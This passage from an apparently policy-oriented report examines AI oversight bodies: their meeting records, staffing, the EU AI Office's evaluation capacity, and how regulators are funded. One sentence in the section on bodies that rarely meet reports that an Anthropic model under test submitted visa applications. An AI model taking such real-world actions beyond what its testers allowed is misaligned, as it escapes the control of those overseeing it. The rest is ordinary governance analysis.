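The committees and NIH offered a milder explanation, that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines. Some evidence supports this. On 14 May 2004 Amy Patterson, who directed the responsible NIH office, wrote to all the committees because her office had received "a number of queries" about preparing minutes and giving the public access to them (Patterson (2004), in *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*). Hammond's letters may well have prompted those questions. But a committee that had to ask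 how to prepare minutes almost thirty years after the system began probably hadn't been keeping good ones.

Problems continued after the guidance became clearer. The Sunshine Project ran a second survey in 2006 and warned that it would complain formally to NIH about any committee that did not reply. A later talk at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation drew on four to five years of survey data from hundreds of institutions and still reported "serious ongoing problems" (CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees*).

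NIH now requires institutions to post approved minutes on a public website for meetings from 1 June 2025 onwards, so people no longer have to request them from each institution. Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2025) list by name the ten members who attended a video meeting on 3 November 2025 and the three who did not. Anyone who knows the committee's quorum can tell whether the meeting was valid.

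Even where committees must post their minutes, one that never meets has none to post, so its web page may look much like that of a committee that is slow with its paperwork. A public calendar of required meetings, showing which ones were missed, would distinguish the two.

### The record of the AI bodies

The EU's AI Board has the best meeting record of the new bodies. The European Commission lists eight meetings from 10 September 2024 to 11 June 2026, an average of one every three months. The longest gap, from 30 June to 24 October 2025, was just under four months. The Commission also lists meetings on 17 September and 18 November 2026, but it already listed both dates in June, so the list alone does not show that they took place.

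The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets no minimum number of meetings for the Board. It does require the advisory forum, a group of outside stakeholders that advises the Commission and the Board, to meet at least twice a year. The Commission established the forum on 1 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act Advisory Forum*. On a strict reading, the forum has until the end of May 2027 to hold its first two meetings.

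In the table, a question mark means that the point is open. It does not mean that the answer is zero.

| Body | Members | Meetings required | Meetings held | Public minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Board | One representative per member state | No minimum in the AI Act | 8 by 11 June 2026; 2 more listed for 17 September and 18 November 2026 | Yes |
| EU scientific panel | 60, named on 1 June 2026 | ? | At least 1, on 9 October 2026 | ? |
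| EU advisory forum | Forum established on 1 June 2026; number of members ? | At least 2 a year | ? | ? |
| US National AI Advisory Committee | 27 at first, in 2022; current number ? | ? | Latest known vote on 28 January 2025 | ? |
| White House AI task force (not statutory) | Senior officials and some outsiders | None in statute | First official meeting on 15 October 2026 | ? |

Texas created an AI council by law in 2025. The table does not include it, but readers could check its agendas and minutes to see whether it meets.

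The American committee is the most worrying case because its official page listed no upcoming meetings in July 2026, almost eighteen months after its latest known vote, though this doesn't prove that it stopped meeting in between. It is too early to say much about the newer EU bodies. Minutes also tend to appear late. For example, the data protection board approved the minutes of its January 2026 plenary seven weeks after the meeting.

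The AI Board's regular schedule is a poor guide to what it decides. At its second meeting, members adopted terms of reference for their sub-groups. At the third, in March 2025, they agreed on joint work to explain the Act and help firms comply with it, and made several decisions about sub-groups and observers, according to the published minutes. The European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026) describes a meeting of mostly presentations and updates, including one on a draft code of practice for labelling AI-generated content.

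The European Board for Digital Services, a sister body of the AI Board, brings together the national authorities for online platforms. At its eighteenth meeting, in April 2026, members gave their views on the Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok and four pornographic platforms, according to the European Commission's *Press statement European Board Digital Services* (2026). The Commission posted the agenda, attendance list and minutes on the same page. The AI Board could not discuss comparable findings for most of its existence, because the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026. It will be fairer to criticise the AI Board if its minutes from 2027 still contain mainly updates.

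### A body that met quickly without a mandate

President Trump's AI task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory basis. News of its creation came on 3 October 2026, and it held its first official meeting twelve days later. By contrast, the EU's scientific panel had no members for almost fifteen months. In *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, Gold (2026) reported for Semafor that the task force's members adopted a charter and agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology.

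Like the AI Board, the task force could start quickly because its leading members already worked for the government. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and that the vice president and the defence secretary are members. It also had the president's attention, which a law cannot guarantee.

The White House gave the task force 120 days to report. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* mentioned that period when the task force was created, while Gold counts it from the adoption of the charter, so the report is due on about 31 January or 12 February 2027. The short deadline gives members a strong reason to meet now but perhaps none to meet afterwards, and no law requires the task force to still exist in March 2027. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives,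 objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

The task force's early output is mostly plans. It intends to design a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks, and to set up a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

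On 3 December task force members met the companies that had signed the administration's voluntary AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. That agreement is more concrete than anything from the October meeting, but it's unclear whether the task force itself met the companies or only some of its members did. The White House wrote the public accounts of both meetings, which don't show whether anyone disagreed.

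### Whether a body that rarely meets can oversee

Critics of inactive boards often argue that a body that rarely meets does not oversee. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The law gives the oversight task to the members, who must act together.
2. The members can act together only in meetings.
3. The body meets too rarely to deal with the matters that reach it.

If all three hold, the body is not doing the oversight that the law assigned to it.

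The first premise holds for the biosafety committees, whose approval a scientist needs before an experiment, and for the EU's scientific panel, where a majority of all members must back a formal alert. It does not hold for most cases at the MSPB and the NLRB, because judges and regional directors could decide those without the members.

The AI Board made two of its most important decisions so far on dates that aren't on its list of meetings. Its members confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the code of practice for general-purpose models was adequate, and did the same for the code on AI-generated content on 9 July 2026. They presumably agreed in writing or at a session the Commission doesn't list. Someone who counted only the listed meetings would miss both decisions.

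Whether the third premise holds depends on how fast matters arrive and how long they can safely wait. If meetings are evenly spaced, a matter that arises at a random time waits on average for half the gap between two meetings. Uneven spacing lengthens the average wait because more matters fall into the long gaps. Over the AI Board's first eight meetings, such a matter would wait about seven weeks on average, which is fine for guidance on medical devices but much too slow for a model that is causing harm now. If a council meets every six months, the average wait is three months, so no such body should be the only one able to respond to an emergency.

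The argument is therefore strongest against a body with exclusive powers, no way to vote in writing and no recent meetings. Rajasthan's council comes close to this description. A state official confirmed that it had made no suggestions, although making them was one of its main purposes. The argument proves very little about a body that meets three times a year instead of four.

Defenders of a body that seldom meets usually reply that it works between meetings, which can be true, as the AI Board's codes show. The White House task force also took its first "action" before its first official meeting, after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). But a body that did nothing between meetings could make the same claim. Dated records of written votes, with the number of members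 who took part, would show whether a body had worked between meetings. So would the minutes of sub-groups, where much of a board's detailed work takes place.

Another defence is that staff do the overseeing. In the Indian state of Rajasthan, officials kept producing annual reports without the council, so some work continued. But a council of outside members is supposed to check those officials, and officials who write the council's report are partly reporting on themselves. The records to ask for are the written delegation that lets staff act for the members and a log of what staff decided under it. If no delegation exists, the staff's work may be useful, but it isn't the oversight the law described.

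The strongest objection to counting meetings is that it rewards empty ones. If an auditor or a newspaper ranks bodies by how often they meet, the easiest way for a body to improve its rank is to hold short meetings that decide nothing. India's Central Council made 13 field visits over its six years, and they produced no results. A better record would list each decision, who had to act on it, and what that person did by a set date.

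Even that can mislead when a committee approves everything it sees. The committee may not be looking closely, or scientists may fix their plans beforehand because they know it will look closely. Comparing the first version of each application with the approved version would help to separate these explanations. A biosafety committee could publish a yearly count of the applications it had changed without revealing anything sensitive about the experiments.

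## Budgets and staff

An oversight body has adequate resources if it has enough money and suitable people to finish the tasks the law gives it while the results are still useful. This depends on its workload as much as its budget, so ten inspectors may be plenty for 50 AI systems but far too few for 5,000. A panel of outside experts can review a file in an afternoon, but testing an AI model, or checking a firm's claims about one, takes engineers and lawyers weeks and requires computing power.

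### The duty in the AI Act

Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires governments to give their national authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources". According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 70*, each authority needs a "sufficient number" of permanently available staff who together understand AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Governments must reassess these needs every year.

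The article sets no minimum budget or headcount, which makes this duty much harder to enforce than the duty to name an authority. To prove that an authority with twelve staff is inadequate, the Commission would have to show how much work the authority has and how long each task takes, and the government could answer with its own estimates. The government would probably win that argument now, because most of the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 and the authority has little work to staff for until then.

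Staffing needs also depend on how a government divides the work. Cyprus gave every role to one commissioner, while Ireland spread market surveillance over fifteen bodies. On a strict reading, each of the fifteen needs staff who cover the whole list of skills. Ireland could lend experts from one body to another, but it would be unclear whether a body that borrows its only AI engineer has that engineer "permanently available".

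The reports required by Article 70(6) should supply the missing evidence. Governments had to tell the Commission by 2 August 2025 how much money and staff their authorities had and whether these were adequate, and they must report again every two years. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, which can discuss them and make recommendations, but the Board's members represent the governments that wrote the reports. Article 70 does not require anyone to publish them, and no government appears to have published its first one. Governments that had not named an authority by the deadline would have had little to report.

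The next reports are due on 2 August 2027, four months before most of the high-risk rules apply. They will be the Board's last scheduled chance to spot a shortage before then. The European Commission acknowledged in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that effective enforcement would also depend on member states designating their authorities properly and resourcing them adequately.

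Kai Zenner and the independent technology analyst Maria Koomen are gloomier. In Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026), Koomen says that more than 300 EU and national bodies share the enforcement of the AI Act and the EU's two main laws on large online platforms, and that many of them lack the staff, expertise or independence to act consistently. Both want a single Digital Enforcement Agency, so they have a reason to stress the weaknesses of the present arrangement. Their concern is plausible, but "many" doesn't tell us how many bodies are affected. Governments' unpublished reports are the obvious place to look for a figure.

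### How many people work at the AI Office

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they cover different parts of the office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave the highest figure in June 2026 in answer to a question from a member of the European Parliament, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Over 40 of those staff worked in the office's AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds.

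Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that two of the office's units have a combined staff of 71. One handles AI regulation and compliance, and the other examines how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. These two units do most of the enforcement and have about half of the office's staff. According to the European Commission, the other units work on subjects such as robotics research and innovation policy.

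| Date | Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | More than 140 | The whole office | Pisonero Hernández |
| June 2026 | Over 40 | The AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 36 | The unit that evaluates models | Stan |
| About the end of July 2026 | 71 | The compliance and advanced-model units together | Politis |
| During 2027 | About 40 more posts | The same two units | Politis |

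The unit with 36 people is probably the safety unit, which had over 40 a month earlier. The higher figure may include seconded staff or recruits who had not yet started, or some people may have left. If the safety unit has between 36 and the low forties, the compliance unit has roughly 30 to 35.

*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described 38 additional staff planned for 2027 who would begin monitoring AI companies. Politis reports that these are mostly jobs the Commission was still advertising. The number matches an estimate from November 2025, when the Commission proposed to move some supervision from national authorities to the office. It calculated that the extra work would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other tasks, leaving 38 to recruit. If the new recruits do that work, they will do little to relieve the people who evaluate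 models.

The office has grown. In December 2024, Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament for whom Zenner works, wrote in European Business Review that it had about 85 staff, some 30 of them working on the AI Act. By autumn 2025 it had more than 125 people and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Virkkunen still said "more than 140" the following June, so recruitment had probably fallen behind. The office had by then reached the size the Commission first planned, which was also more than 140 according to Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, but the Commission made that plan before it proposed the additional supervision tasks.

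### The work waiting for them

On 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq. Firms have to answer these requests. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office. The companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

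Another set of requests covered the safety and security of models, independent evaluations, and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the firms that received these requests, although Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The total number of firms under scrutiny is therefore unknown, because the figure of "more than 30" covers only the requests on copyright and transparency.

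The office also has to handle whistleblower reports and complaints from the public and from businesses that build products on other firms' models. Transformer puts the office's responsibilities at well over 100. Many of these are small or occasional, so it is hard to tell from the total how many staff the office needs.

The best-known staffing target for the EU AI Office comes from Pour Demain, a think tank. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) reports that Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget look inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He does not give the calculation behind the target, so his account does not show whether Pour Demain based it on the number of models, the time each task takes or the size of other regulators. This is worth checking before using the number, because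 a target based on tasks would need revising after the recent changes to the office's duties.

The target covers supervisory staff alone, so it is much more ambitious than the 160 or so people the whole office had hoped to have by the end of 2025. The two enforcement units would have about 111 people if the Commission filled all the posts planned for 2027 and nobody left. Even if all of them worked on general-purpose models, the units would be about 49 short of 160. Voss had asked for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units. His number and Zenner's call for a new agency come from the same parliamentary office, so they are not fully independent opinions.

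### Staff-days for each model

A rough calculation helps to show whether 36 evaluators are few or many. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The evaluation unit has 36 people, and all of them can contribute to evaluations.
2. Each works 220 days a year, which gives 7,920 staff-days.
3. They spend half of that time on evaluations, or 3,960 staff-days. The rest goes on information requests, guidance, meetings, training and management.
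4. Ten developers each release three models a year that need a separate evaluation, making 30 models.

Dividing 3,960 by 30 gives 132 staff-days for each model, enough for six people to work on it for 22 working days, or about a month. Only the number of staff comes from a published source. The other inputs are guesses, and changing them changes the result a lot.

| Change to the assumptions | Staff-days per model |
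|---|---|
| None | 132 |
| Staff spend only a quarter of their time on evaluations | 66 |
| There are 60 models instead of 30 | 66 |
| Both of these changes | 33 |
| The unit gains 20 people | 205 |
| One disputed case occupies ten of the evaluators full-time all year | 59 |

A month is probably enough for six people to run established tests and read the developer's safety documents closely, but it is unlikely to be enough to invent new tests for a model with unfamiliar abilities. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, also take longer to check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, points out in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that earlier methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. To find serious mistakes along the way, an evaluator has to examine every step.

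The last row of the table may be the most realistic, because a developer with a large legal budget can dispute the office's methods, its access to the model and its findings, and each dispute takes staff away from other models. The office can protect itself by being selective. It is allowed to evaluate a model when the information it has received is insufficient or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, but it does not have to evaluate every model. If it chose five models a year, it would have 792 staff-days for each, but nobody at the office would test the other 25. How it chose the five would therefore matter more than the size of the team.

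### Britain's budget and America's

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, has about £66 million a year. The US AI centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure, according to a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by La Nación. At the exchange rate Transformer used in 2025, £66 million is about $89 million, which makes the ratio closer to one ninth. Different exchange rates or budget years could explain the discrepancy.

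A budget for one year can't be fairly compared with one that covers several. Transformer, citing the think tank Center for Future Generations, reports that the British institute began with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million. Those were starting sums, so neither is comparable to America's yearly $10 million. A fair comparison with Australia's AI safety institute would likewise need its spending in the same single year, excluding start-up money and multi-year totals.

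The British institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Its budget is roughly £264,000 per employee, well above a normal public salary, so much of it probably pays for computing and outside research. The institute can spend heavily on evaluation partly because it has no law to enforce, whereas staff at the AI Office have to write guidance, send legally binding requests and prepare cases that a court might later examine.

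The British institute has a large technical team but cannot make firms cooperate, while the AI Office has strong powers but a smaller evaluation team. The American centre has little money and relies on voluntary agreements. It has also stopped publishing its safety research, though lack of money may not be the reason, since it also has no permanent director. OpenAI, one of the firms whose models the centre would test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

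### Why public bodies struggle to hire

Pay is the most obvious problem. AI Office job advertisements in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, taxed at low rates, according to Transformer. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn $1 million or more, and a few earn hundreds of millions. Even $1 million is more than eight times the top of the office's range, a gap far too large for the low taxes to close.

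The comparison is too harsh, because the office does not have to hire the industry's best-paid researchers. Many of the people it needs are lawyers, security testers and academics, who will find its salaries more attractive. It has also recruited some well-qualified specialists, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. People who care about the work will accept lower pay, but only up to a point, and some will want to return to better-paid jobs after a few years.

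Slow hiring may do as much harm. Recruitment takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until about the end of July 2026. The office therefore had no lead scientific adviser for around nineteen months while it was preparing to use its powers.

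The AI Office's staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission is under political pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, says the pool of European AI specialists is very small. Many have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The British institute accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles and pays above ordinary civil service rates. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025.

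A bigger budget could pay for more posts at the AI Office, but changing the salary scale, speeding up recruitment or opening the posts to foreign citizens would also require the Commission or legislators to change the rules. The number of filled posts is therefore a better sign of the office's capacity than the budget for them.

### An audit of New York's hiring law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the city's law on AI in hiring, Local Law 144, since July 2023, long enough for auditors to assess its enforcement. The law covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, describes it as the first in the world to make firms carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that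 employers must have an independent auditor test each tool every year, post the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), and made 13 recommendations. They called enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes, and criticised the accuracy of the department's reviews and its handling of complaints.

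Complaints trigger enforcement, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. But the auditors found that job applicants often do not know when a tool has screened them, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants who did suspect it could call the city's 311 hotline, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools went wrong, according to N'dure's guide to the law. The department therefore cannot treat a low number of complaints as a sign that employers are complying.

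The department and the auditors looked at the same firms under the same law, so neither a lack of legal power nor a difference in the sample can explain why the department missed so much. The auditors evidently looked harder, knew better what to look for, or both. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post their audits. In those cases, an official who checks only a company's website cannot tell whether the company has no AI tool or is hiding one.

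The audit is weaker evidence about staff numbers because it compares only results. The city might have missed the cases because it had too few staff, they lacked training, or managers gave the law a low priority. Twice as many officials using the same checks could have missed the same cases. The auditors may also have spent far more time on each company than a regulator could when covering a whole city. Their 17 findings are potential violations, and the department might have dropped some after hearing from the employers.

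A review of 32 companies is also not enough to establish how many employers in the city break the law. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every published audit and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. Employers have broad discretion to decide whether the law covers them, so this low figure may not mean mass non-compliance. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and some employers say that theirs do not. A firm without a published audit may be breaking the law, may have judged correctly that the law does not apply, or may have judged wrongly. Finding out which requires an investigator with the power to ask for documents.

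### What a small team can do

The best argument that small regulators can work rests on that power. Christoph says the AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and then order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Demanding documents shifts much of the work to the firm, whose staff must gather and explain the information. If reading and following up one reply took ten staff-days, thirty replies would take 300. A compliance unit of about 30 people could do that in two weeks if it did nothing else.

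A regulator does not need as many staff as the companies it regulates, partly because fines give firms a reason to answer properly. According to Mondaq, a provider that ignores a request about a general-purpose model, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a very large firm, 3% of turnover is far more than the cost of answering honestly. One well-prepared case could also influence firms that the office never contacts.

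Early enforcement of the EU's law on online platforms shows that a regulator can start work quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that a small one can finish. *Enforcement spotlight spring 2025* (Centre for Future Generations, 2025) reports that in the first year the Commission sent 17 requests for information and opened seven formal proceedings under the article that makes large platforms assess their risks. These were 27% of its actions against large technology companies under that law, which implies a total of about 90. Christoph notes that the team responsible was larger than the AI Office's and had experience from competition cases, and that none of the early proceedings led to a fine within the first year.

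Outside evaluators can add skills that a public body cannot hire, and the AI Office may appoint them from its scientific panel. The office's staff still have to decide what the evaluators test, arrange access to the model and judge the results. Christoph also warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. The office and the developers may compete for the same people.

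Checking whether an answer is true is the hardest part to delegate. New York's department could see what employers had chosen to post, but it still missed most of what the auditors found. An AI developer could likewise send a reply that looks complete but leaves out an embarrassing test result. Fines deter this only if the firm thinks the regulator might find out, so even a regulator that relies mainly on documents needs enough technical staff to check some of them thoroughly.

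More money does not guarantee enforcement. The Merit Systems Protection Board kept its staff through five years without a quorum but could not issue final decisions in cases that reached its members. Britain's well-funded institute cannot fine anyone. A larger budget helps most when a body already has powers, leaders willing to use them and a clear list of work it cannot complete.

Europe's data protection authorities have enforced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, since 2018 and can fine a firm up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Christoph writes that fragmentation across the 27 national authorities has slowed enforcement, and that critics have accused some of them of inconsistency and a lack of resources. The authorities had the power to fine from the start, so these problems count against the idea that large fines make up for a small staff.

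This does not prove that money was the main problem, because the procedure could also cause delays. Authorities must cooperate on cross-border cases, as Marcelin explains, so even a well-funded authority may have to wait for the others. The EU has since adopted new procedural rules for these cases. The AI Office avoids this delay when it enforces the rules on general-purpose models, because the Commission alone decides on fines. National authorities under the AI Act can face the same delay when they need help from another country. Some of them, like the Dutch one, are data protection authorities that will have to find staff for the new work.

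A researcher would need each authority's budget, staff, incoming cases and final decisions for the same years to separate the effect of money from that of procedure. Total fines would be a poor measure. Ireland's authority leads many cases against large American platforms because their European headquarters are there, so its fines depend on where firms locate as well as on its budget. A more informative approach would be to follow one authority before and after a budget increase and see whether it closed more cases, closed them faster and won more of them in court.

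## Dedicated funds and fees on developers

Oversight bodies get their money in four main ways. Each protects the body from one kind of pressure and exposes it to another.

| Way of paying | How it works | What it protects against | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | A legislature votes the money each year | Firms have no direct hold on the regulator, and elected politicians can stop waste | One hostile or late budget can stop the work |
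| Dedicated fund | A law reserves money for one purpose, often from a named levy | Ministers cannot easily spend the money elsewhere | Money piles up because nobody has to spend it by a set date |
| Fees on regulated firms | Firms pay a charge, often tied to the regulator's costs | Taxpayers do not bear the cost, and income can grow with the industry | Payers may gain influence, and income may fall when firms leave |
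| Fines kept by the regulator | The regulator keeps some or all of the penalties it imposes | Money grows when violations do | The regulator gains from violations and goes short if firms comply |

Many countries combine dedicated funds with fees on industry. India collects a levy from builders and puts it into separate funds, while New York will charge AI developers to fund an office inside a state department. A regulator funded by fees may still need the legislature to authorise its spending.

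A dedicated fund can fail in three ways. The government may never create it, perhaps because the law permits it but doesn't require it, or because nobody writes the rules it needs. The fund may exist but have no money. Or its managers may leave the money unspent or use it for something else. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, has repeatedly named New York among the states that spend emergency-call charges on other things.

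Outsiders need different records to spot each failure. A founding decree shows that the fund exists, and an account balance shows that it has money. Only a breakdown of spending shows whether the fund used the money as the law intended, since a fund can report high income without spending any of it.

### India's construction workers' funds

Two Indian laws of 1996 set up a levy for the welfare of building workers. The levy can be between 1% and 2% of the cost of construction, and the government set it at 1%. An employer therefore owes ₹5 million on a building that costs ₹500 million. The money goes to a welfare board in each state, which must spend it on benefits such as pensions, accident payments and medical help. Workers aged 18 to 60 can register if they have done at least 90 days of building work in the past year.

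The boards spent only about a quarter of the money the levy raised. In its judgment of 19 March 2018 in *National Campaign Committee for Central Legislation on Construction Labour v. Union of India*, India's Supreme Court put total collections at more than ₹37,400 crore and spending at about ₹9,500 crore. The national auditor had told the court that some of the money spent went on laptops and washing machines, and the judges were not sure that even the amount spent had helped the workers.

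According to the 2018 judgment, governments were also slow to form the boards and the advisory committees that were supposed to guide them. Campaigners brought the case in 2006, ten years after Parliament passed the laws. In January 2010 the court gave states three months to set up boards with full-time staff, and told the boards to meet at least every two months or as often as their rules required.

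The 1996 law probably made the hoarding worse by limiting a board's spending on salaries and administration to 5% of its total expenses in a year, presumably to prevent waste. A board whose expenses total ₹10 crore can spend only ₹50 lakh of that on running itself, even if it has ₹1,000 crore in the bank. A new board may therefore be unable to hire the staff it needs to register workers, and it can't pay workers until they are registered.

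Spending eventually rose. In March 2020, when the pandemic closed building sites, the central government urged states to send the workers cash. The labour ministry said the boards had about ₹52,000 crore available and some 35 million registered workers. By 30 September 2024 the states reported cumulative spending of about ₹67,700 crore, seven times the figure in the 2018 judgment, and more than 57 million registered workers. The spending total alone doesn't show how much money is still idle, because collections and interest have grown too. India's new labour codes, in force since November 2025, replaced both 1996 laws but kept the levy.

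These boards are good evidence that a legally protected source of income can bring in money for two decades while the body it pays for barely functions. The levy had a rate, a payer and a collector, but no official lost anything when a board failed to spend. Because the boards pay benefits and do not regulate anyone, they can't show how an AI regulator would use its money.

### CalCompute and Vietnam's AI fund

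California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, describes a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which would give researchers and others access to the computing power that advanced AI needs. A consortium inside the state's Government Operations Agency is supposed to design it and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The CalCompute section takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it, and SB 53 included no appropriation.

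Under this clause, the agency has no duty to form the consortium until the money arrives, and until then it misses no legal deadline if the report never appears. Legislators got credit for announcing CalCompute in 2025 but left the decision to fund it to a later budget. The Budget Act for the fiscal year beginning in July 2026 should show whether they have funded it. A plan or a press release would not satisfy the clause.

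Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that provides for a National AI Development Fund. The law took effect on 1 March 2026, but this does not show that the fund has paid out any money, because the government has to set it up and write its rules. A decree, an opening balance and a first grant would show that it is operating. The fund and CalCompute are both meant mainly to support AI development, so neither would pay for inspectors even if fully operational.

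### A regulator outside the yearly budget

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces consumer law against banks and lenders. Congress expected those firms to lobby against the Bureau's budget, so a 2010 law let it take its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Each quarter the director requests the amount "reasonably necessary", up to a yearly limit. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement 7–2 in May 2024. The penalties the Bureau collects go into a separate fund that mainly compensates victims, and do not pay for its operations.

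In February 2025, less than a year after that victory, the Bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, requested no money for the next quarter and called the Bureau's existing balance of about $712 million excessive. In July Congress cut the Bureau's yearly funding limit from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. At the new rate, the 2025 limit of $823 million would have been about $446 million.

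The Justice Department then made a legal argument, in November 2025, for paying nothing. Under the 2010 law, the money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The department's lawyers read this as profits, and the Federal Reserve had had no profits since 2022. A federal judge, Amy Berman Jackson, rejected that reading on 30 December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

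The design protected the CFPB from a hostile yearly vote but not from a director who wanted a smaller agency, because the money moved only if the director asked for it. A law could close this gap by making the transfer automatic, setting a minimum amount, and requiring the director to justify any unspent balance. But Congress could still rewrite the formula, as it did with the 2025 cut.

### New York's RAISE Act office

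New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the act's sponsors promised a dedicated office "funded by fees on developers themselves". In January 2026 Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), to be housed in the Department of Financial Services, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). She signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

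The department is a sensible host because it already calculates and collects charges from the banks and insurers it supervises to cover its costs.

Only large developers will pay. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, these are firms with yearly revenue of at least $500 million, including affiliates, that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each owes a "pro rata share" of the office's operating expenses, which could be proportional to its revenue or number of models, or the same for every firm.

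The office uses registrations to identify which developers to bill. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with its business names, addresses and main owners, and renew it every two years or when its ownership changes, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that developers have until 1 January to register. The department will publish a list of the firms that have filed, so outsiders will be able to count the firms that pay.

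The office is still tiny. In September, Hochul announced the appointment of its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that existing department staff were already preparing for the law and that more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months. The state does not appear to have published a budget or a total number of posts. The department presumably paid for the preparation done before any developer registered.

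The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The center has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. This money is separate from DIGIT's budget, but it may pay for much of the technical work that DIGIT cannot do alone. Donors can stop giving, though, and readers would need their names to know whether any of them has a stake in an AI company.

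The fees also don't fund all of the enforcement. DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its statement or to correct false information. Larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, require action by the attorney general. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that she announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The fees pay for DIGIT's operating expenses, so her unit probably depends on the ordinary state budget. New York could then have a well-funded office that receives incident reports and too few lawyers to act on them.

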